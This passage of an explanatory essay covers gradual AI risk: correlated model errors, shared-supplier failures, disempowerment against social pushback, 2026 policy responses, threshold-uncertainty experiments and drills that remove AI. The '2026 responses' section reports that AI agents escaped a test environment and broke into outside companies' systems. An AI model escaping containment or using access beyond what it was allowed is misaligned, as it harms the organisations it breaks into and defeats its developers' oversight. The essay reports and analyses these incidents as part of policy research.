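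Shashwat Goel and colleagues also reported in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get better. If both results hold, institutions could lose their independence just by upgrading their models, without changing suppliers and even though each upgrade is an improvement. Some of the measured agreement may come from errors in the tests, however. When a test's answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same error. This affects accurate models most, since they make few real errors. The 2025 results also come mostly from test questions, so how often models fail together in hospitals or banks is still uncertain.

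In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, listed dependence on a few AI suppliers among the main vulnerabilities. It also warned that widespread use of the same models and data could make markets move together. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a similar concern in April 2025, comparing the danger that many firms would misjudge the same risk to the collective mispricing of debt before the 2008 crisis. Both warned about what could happen as AI adoption grows, and neither claimed that AI had already caused such an episode.

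A clear example of a shared supplier failing came on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters relied on them. Although CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some companies took days to recover.

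On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT and two rival AI services, Claude and Perplexity, all had outages. One explanation, which the companies did not confirm, is that ChatGPT's users moved to the other two and overloaded them. Many organisations now plan to switch to a second AI supplier if the first one fails. If that supplier doesn't have enough spare capacity for all of them, these plans won't work for everyone when they switch at once.

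An outage is obvious, and most organisations can wait a few hours for a service to come back, even if their staff are out of practice. A shared error is harder to deal with because nothing stops working. Somebody has to notice that the answers are wrong, and a second model may well give the same wrong answers. A doctor who can still find an adenoma unaided is a more independent check, provided she looks before she sees what the AI has marked.

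## Whether societies notice and push back

The collapse that Kasirzadeh describes and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would both take years, so both require people to let the damage continue. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, finds this implausible. He argues that in both accounts, feedback only makes the risk worse and people are onlookers while technology changes society.

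In Kasirzadeh's final stage, society loses its ability to correct itself, so she assumes it has some to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues discuss votes and strikes before arguing that both would lose their force. But neither account gives much space to people who see what is happening and organise against it.

### What the gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička describes several social processes that could redirect a gradual trend. One is how people interpret a technology, because they act on what they believe about it. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for layoffs may matter more politically than whether AI caused them.

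People who share an interpretation may also organise. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička also discusses the printing press, which let reformers spread their ideas widely but did not cause the Reformation by itself. He expects AI to create one bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on it and another of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled, so they may find it easier to organise than earlier generations did.

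Institutions can also change how a technology develops. In 1846 the British Parliament passed the Gauge Act, which settled a long commercial fight over the width of railway tracks. Countries also respond differently to the same technology. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections may help it absorb job losses. He also thinks the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI more tightly than the US government does. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, and doubts a single global slide into disempowerment.

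Jedlička's last group of processes is psychological. People who feel their freedom is threatened often try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance. But people also form attachments to machines. He cites a controlled study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and used them as a source of security when their mothers were away. He expects some people to defend AI because of such attachments while others rebel against it.

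These cases are good evidence that people resist disruptive technology, but weaker evidence that resistance works. Parliament made breaking machines a capital crime in 1812, and the textile industry went on mechanising. The Swing rioters had more success, as threshing machines did not return on the old scale afterwards, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé. The Gauge Act partly supports the other side, because once everybody has adopted a standard, a bad one is just as hard to change as a good one. Conflict can also be part of a collapse instead of a balancing feedback, as in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, where society falls apart through riots and wars.

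### The social singularity

The "technological singularity" is a supposed point at which AI rapidly surpasses human abilities and transforms society. Jedlička proposes a separate *social singularity*, a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect the technological one. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or slow regulation alone would not count.

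Social upheaval can therefore come before the technology, reversing the usual order. Predicting a singularity could even frighten enough people into preventing it. On a smaller scale, the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how Hollywood studios could use AI, although AI had not yet replaced many screenwriters.

Jedlička doesn't claim that people would win. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not be as lucky with AI that is smarter than they are. Much of the original worry therefore remains. If unrest comes only after a long decline, it matters whether governments and employers still need the protesters.

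The equation used earlier for human influence, dx/dt = x(1 − x) − a, can show how much pushback would be enough. It treats a, the rate at which influence passes to AI, as fixed, but in Jedlička's view people would reduce it as they noticed their losses. Suppose that

a = 0.30 − p(1 − x)

where p is the strength of the pushback and 1 − x is the influence people have lost. With no pushback, a stays at 0.30 and people's influence drains away completely. If p is 0.2, influence settles at about 0.64. If people push back that strongly only half the time, so that p averages 0.1, influence settles at 0.50 and can't recover from below 0.40. If they do so only a third of the time, it drains away again.

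The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a reaction that fades between alarms may only delay the loss. The reaction would also be weaker if people compared their influence with last year's instead of with what they had at the start.

### The responses of 2026

Events in 2026 provide a first test of the dispute, though they cover a short period and come mostly from the United States. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during tests.

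Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the episode had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

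On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 within a week. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. The signatories explain, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

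The letter supports Jedlička's point that skilled workers can organise, and these workers have unusual leverage because their employers compete to hire them. But that leverage would shrink if AI took over AI research, which is what the letter is about.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after another incident in September. It resumed on 1 October, after strengthening its defences and blocking the models' internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research later reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. In September OpenAI also shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1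 Astra, after internal safety tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal.

Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones.

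Six weeks is a meaningful delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but it is short compared with the years over which gradual disempowerment would happen. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is still racing towards superintelligence. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company can sometimes be cautious without losing its investors' support.

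### Pledges and voluntary promises

Other events of 2026 look more like drift. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers, and that it would fall behind if it slowed alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

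This fits Rasmussen's picture of an organisation pushed towards the edge of safety by economic pressure. It fits the normalization of deviance less well, because Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons for it, and many close observers accused it of breaking its word. The policy also became stricter in some respects. Anthropic's April revision let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Still, the November delay was voluntary, whereas the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell short.

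Governments have relied on voluntary promises too. In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and says Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The first deadlines came on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

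States have gone further than Congress. Illinois has passed a law on auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called that summer's incidents a "warning shot" and urged the companies to coordinate on pacing development, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

Congress had passed none of its main bills on advanced AI by early December, although the proposals had become stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would each create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. They prefer a draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal testing body limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. However, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it had one Republican backer. Democrats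 will control both houses from January, but Trump has opposed anything that might hold the industry back.

### Events or slow erosion

People seem to respond more readily to events than to slow erosion. The kill switch bill came two days after a disclosure, and OpenAI's training pauses followed specific incidents. Anthropic gave up its pledge in February, before the public knew about any of that year's break-ins, and began to slow down only after months of alarm. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, cited the incidents as a reason for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

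A rule written in response to an event can also fit that event badly. The kill switch bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others. But the breach that prompted it began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

There is a good case that OpenAI's July disclosure did not prompt these responses. The July letter came a week after the disclosure, but its argument was about a future danger, that automated research could make AI progress too fast to control. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay. His company has an interest in appearing to act on principle, but the delay came more than four months after the disclosure. One of the three bills in Congress grew out of a draft from June. State legislatures rarely pass a law within six weeks,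 so the state laws whose sponsors wrote in September were probably under way before July.

Voters have responded to a slower pressure as well. In an exit poll at the November midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. No single disaster explains this. But data centres are large buildings that use a lot of power and water, so people can see them and argue about them locally, and the exit poll's wording doesn't separate that concern from worries about AI itself. These votes are therefore better evidence that people resist visible slow changes than that they notice hidden ones.

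Incidents may also be how people notice slow change. AI agents could break into other companies only because their abilities had been growing for years, so people who react to the break-ins are partly reacting to that growth. If so, the safest kind of gradual decline is one that produces frequent, visible and limited failures. The doctors, students and banks in the previous section could lose skill or independence without any such failures.

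We can't tell from the record of 2026 how well people notice a gradual loss of skills or influence. A list of responses includes only the changes that people noticed, and most of the responses listed here concern AI systems that act outside their developers' control. Data from a quiet period would be more informative. If companies keep paying for outside audits and legislators keep working on their bills through a year without a serious incident, that would be good evidence of a balancing feedback that doesn't depend on alarm.

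## Acting when the threshold is unknown

Suppose a government can take up to 100 steps that each bring the same benefit. One of those steps would cross a threshold and do as much harm as 20 steps do good. If each step is equally likely to be that one, the first has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing the threshold. After 80 safe steps only 20 remain, so the next step has a 1 in 20 chance, and its expected harm equals its benefit. The government should stop there, even though nothing has gone wrong.

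There may be no threshold. Suppose a government initially thinks this as likely as not, and assumes that a threshold, if there is one, is equally likely to lie at each of 100 steps. After 80 safe steps, it should lower its estimate of the probability that a threshold exists from 1/2 to 1/6. Yet the chance that the next step crosses one rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 120. A safe record lowers both probabilities only if the threshold was much more likely to lie among the early steps.

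A single government that would bear the whole loss from a collapse has a reason to weigh that risk against the benefit of each further step. Usually, though, several parties are putting pressure on the same system, and each keeps the benefit of its own steps but bears only part of the damage.

### Games with a hidden threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how groups act when a threshold is unknown. They had 400 students in Germany play for real money in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

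When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups reached it. For 10 of the 20 groups, the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, but this made no significant difference. In another 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Sixteen of these groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance and also lost.

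If the group is one chip short of a known threshold, buying that chip saves the buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100, an extra chip lowers the risk of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Adding the €0.05 payment brings the buyer's benefit to €0.20, less than the chip's €1 price, although the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. Each student would have ended up with €30 if everyone had bought all 20 chips, but only €20 if everyone had stopped at the ten cheap ones.

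The students with an uncertain threshold were concerned about the danger. On average they proposed a higher group target than the students who knew the threshold, about 166 chips versus 150, but their groups then bought about 78. Only around a fifth of them kept their pledges, compared with 98% of the other students.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about a threshold a group can cope with. The theoretical limit in their game is a range of 15.8 chips, at which an expensive chip is worth exactly €1 to its buyer. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the other six secured at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss. Better science might therefore not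 improve cooperation until it locates the threshold very precisely, and then might improve it a lot.

In those games the range of possible thresholds stayed the same throughout. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played ten rounds, and some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Nine of ten groups contributed at least $120, the expected value of the threshold, when they knew the threshold from the start, compared with three of ten when it stayed very uncertain. Four of ten groups reached $120 after a warning that narrowed the range to within 30% of the threshold, and seven of ten after one that narrowed it to within 10%. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between seven and three could be chance. Even after the narrower warning, only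 two groups paid enough to be certain of safety, which would have cost each player $22 out of $40.

The players were students with small sums at stake, and governments have longer memories and more ways to put pressure on one another. But a government that wants others to hold back probably shouldn't rely on fear of a threshold that nobody can locate. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so joining was in a country's interest as long as others joined. A similar agreement on AI might deny market access to companies that refuse its safety rules. The companies' voluntary promises to slow down look more like the students' pledges than like such an agreement.

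### Four strategies

People can reduce the danger without knowing where the threshold lies. They can keep a fixed margin, rebuild resilience, limit how far a failure spreads, or decide in advance what will make them stop.

A fixed margin means estimating the lowest plausible threshold and staying a set distance below it. People give up output to keep the margin, but the first part of it can require giving up little. In the grazing model, cutting the herd from 0.3 to 0.25 raises the margin before collapse from 0.10 to 0.46 and reduces what the animals eat by only 13%. The weak point is the estimate, because if nobody can rule out a very low threshold, keeping a margin below it may mean never starting the activity. A margin that works also looks wasteful because no collapse occurs, so there is constant pressure to use it up.

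People can rebuild resilience without estimating the threshold. The household with the broken boiler would have survived with a little over £1,000 in savings, about five months of its surplus before the rent went up. Hospitals can keep extra nurses, and companies can use suppliers whose products fail for different reasons. These measures cost money in years when nothing goes wrong. The protection can also be lost when people find other uses for spare capacity, as traders did with the emergency links between Europe's power grids.

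Circuit breakers and separation limit how far a failure spreads. A stock exchange can halt trading after a steep fall, and a power grid can split into parts. For AI, Stix and colleagues recommend limits on access, which serve the same purpose, and checks on whether one system's failures could spread to others. These measures are inconvenient and can cut off help, since a separated region can't draw power from its neighbours. Breakers can also make things worse. In the Iberian blackout, generators that disconnected to protect themselves pushed the voltage higher for those still connected. When China introduced a breaker for its stock market in January 2016, it halted trading for the day twice in the first four days, and the regulator dropped it. Many observers suspected that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

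Finally, people can decide in advance what observation will make them stop. This is the self-torturer's remedy, and it also shifts the burden of proof. Before *Challenger*'s launch, the engineers who thought the cold was dangerous had to prove it, whereas a rule against launching below the coldest temperature yet tested would have required the managers to show that a colder launch was safe.

A rule to halt when a chosen measurement changes will cause some unnecessary halts. Its weakness is that whoever wrote it can usually rewrite it when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The measurement also has to change before the collapse does its damage, which for a pasture means measuring the grass, not the animals. Intermediate targets may help as well. In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, groups that had to reach a target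 by the middle of the game were modestly more likely to reach the final one.

### Passing a threshold briefly

Because nobody knows where the threshold is, a system may already be past it. That isn't always the end of the matter. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate*, showed that a slow system can pass a threshold for a time and still return to its former state. They give a rule for how far and for how long:

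χ < 16τ² / t²

Here t is the time spent above the threshold, and τ is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance once the pressure has settled at its final level. χ is the size of the overshoot divided by the gap between the threshold and that final level. If a system recovers in 10 years and the overshoot is as large as the gap, the overshoot can last for up to 40 years. Doubling the time above the threshold cuts the permitted overshoot to a quarter.

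In a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, with an assumed threshold of 4 °C of warming, the circulation collapsed when warming passed the threshold by 1 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C. When warming passed the threshold by 2 °C but settled within about 1,150 years, the circulation weakened and then recovered. Fast systems can survive only much shorter periods beyond the threshold, which were a few years or decades in models of the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon.

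The result depends on people reducing the pressure quickly, which Ritchie and colleagues say may not be possible for global temperature with available technologies. They also treated each system separately. In *Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades*, Wunderling, Winkelmann and colleagues (2023) linked four systems in a model, so that the melting of Greenland's ice, for example, could help tip the Atlantic circulation. Temporary overshoots raised the risk of tipping by 10 to 72% compared with reaching the same final temperature without an overshoot. The model assumes that all four systems have thresholds, and Wunderling and colleagues warn against using it for predictions.

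The chance of reversing an overshoot is therefore a reason to keep trying after a threshold has been passed, but a poor reason to plan on passing one. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), the researcher Steven Lade worries that people will misread the result as permission to wait.

With AI, the time available to act probably varies widely. An employer that has automated too much can still return to using people while its experienced staff are around to teach others, perhaps for several years. In a market full of similar trading programs, there could be only minutes to act.

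### What monitors of AI would measure

Kasirzadeh proposes central control, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. It would include international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and a coordinated emergency response. She proposes a network of bodies to guard against accumulating harm, each watching one sector and sharing its data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She thinks the current frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks are so separate that harm can build up unnoticed between them.

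These bodies would have to detect when disruptions are approaching a critical threshold. The threshold games suggest that this should not be their first task, because narrowing a very wide range of possible thresholds may not change how governments and companies behave.

Sector monitors could do more good by measuring resilience directly. A health regulator could record how much of its normal work a hospital can do with the AI switched off, how long it takes to recover from an outage, and how many hospitals would turn to the same back-up supplier. A regulator can compare each of these figures with a fixed starting point and set a limit on it, even though none of them shows where the threshold is. Someone also has to compare plans across sectors, because hospitals, banks and power companies might each have an adequate plan that relies on the same data centre, and no single sector's monitor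 would see this.

### Drills that remove the AI

The most direct way to get such figures is to take the AI away on purpose. Software companies already do this with other parts of their systems. Around 2010, Netflix began using a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down some of its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

Finance has gone furthest in making such tests compulsory. British regulators gave banks and insurers until 31 March 2025 to show that they could keep important services running through severe but plausible disruptions. Each firm sets an "impact tolerance", the longest interruption it thinks its customers or the market could bear, and tests itself against that limit. The same test works for a flood, a cyberattack or the loss of an AI supplier. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the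 Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests as well.

Testing firms one at a time misses what happens when they all react at once. In a Bank of England exercise completed in 2024, about 50 financial firms described how they would respond to the same market shock. Some investors had counted on loans that the banks did not intend to make. In a joint drill for AI, many organisations could switch off the same AI supplier on the same day to see whether the backup supplier can serve them all.

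In medicine, the Norwegian colonoscopy trial came close to being a drill, and other fields could easily run drills regularly. Suppose a benefits office handles 400 claims a day with AI, and works without it for one day each year. It handles 300 claims on the first of those days, 240 a year later and 180 the year after that. The office looks equally healthy on every ordinary day. If it had decided at the start to automate nothing more once the figure fell below 250, it would have stopped after the second drill.

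Such drills measure skill, whereas the suggested practice of doing a fifth of one's work unaided is meant to preserve it. The drills also make some claimants wait longer, and a hospital that finds fewer tumours on its AI-free days has put those patients at risk. A drill announced in advance and held on a quiet day makes an organisation look stronger than it would be in a real emergency.

### What caution costs

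The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, because refusing a technology also carries risks. After the Fukushima accident, for example, Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity and replaced the lost power largely with coal and imports. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) put the cost at €3 to 8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

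Caution about AI could do similar harm, since AI can also add to resilience. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI forecasting system into regular service beside its physics-based one. The two work differently, so forecasters can compare them, and better storm warnings protect the people who receive them. But the AI system starts from weather data that the older methods prepare, so the two are not fully independent, and that diversity would be lost if the centre dropped the older model to save money. Similarly, if officials use AI to clear a backlog of cyberattacks and frauds, a rule keeping AI out of government would leave society weaker.

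People can keep most of this benefit while maintaining working back-ups, limiting each system's permissions and practising without the system. Setting a fixed margin or halting means giving up more of it, most clearly when the benefit can't wait, as with a treatment for people who are ill now. These two measures are easiest to justify for steps that remove the means of reversing them. A ministry that waits a year to replace its last experienced caseworkers loses a year's savings, but if it lets them go and the system then fails, it may need several years to train new ones.
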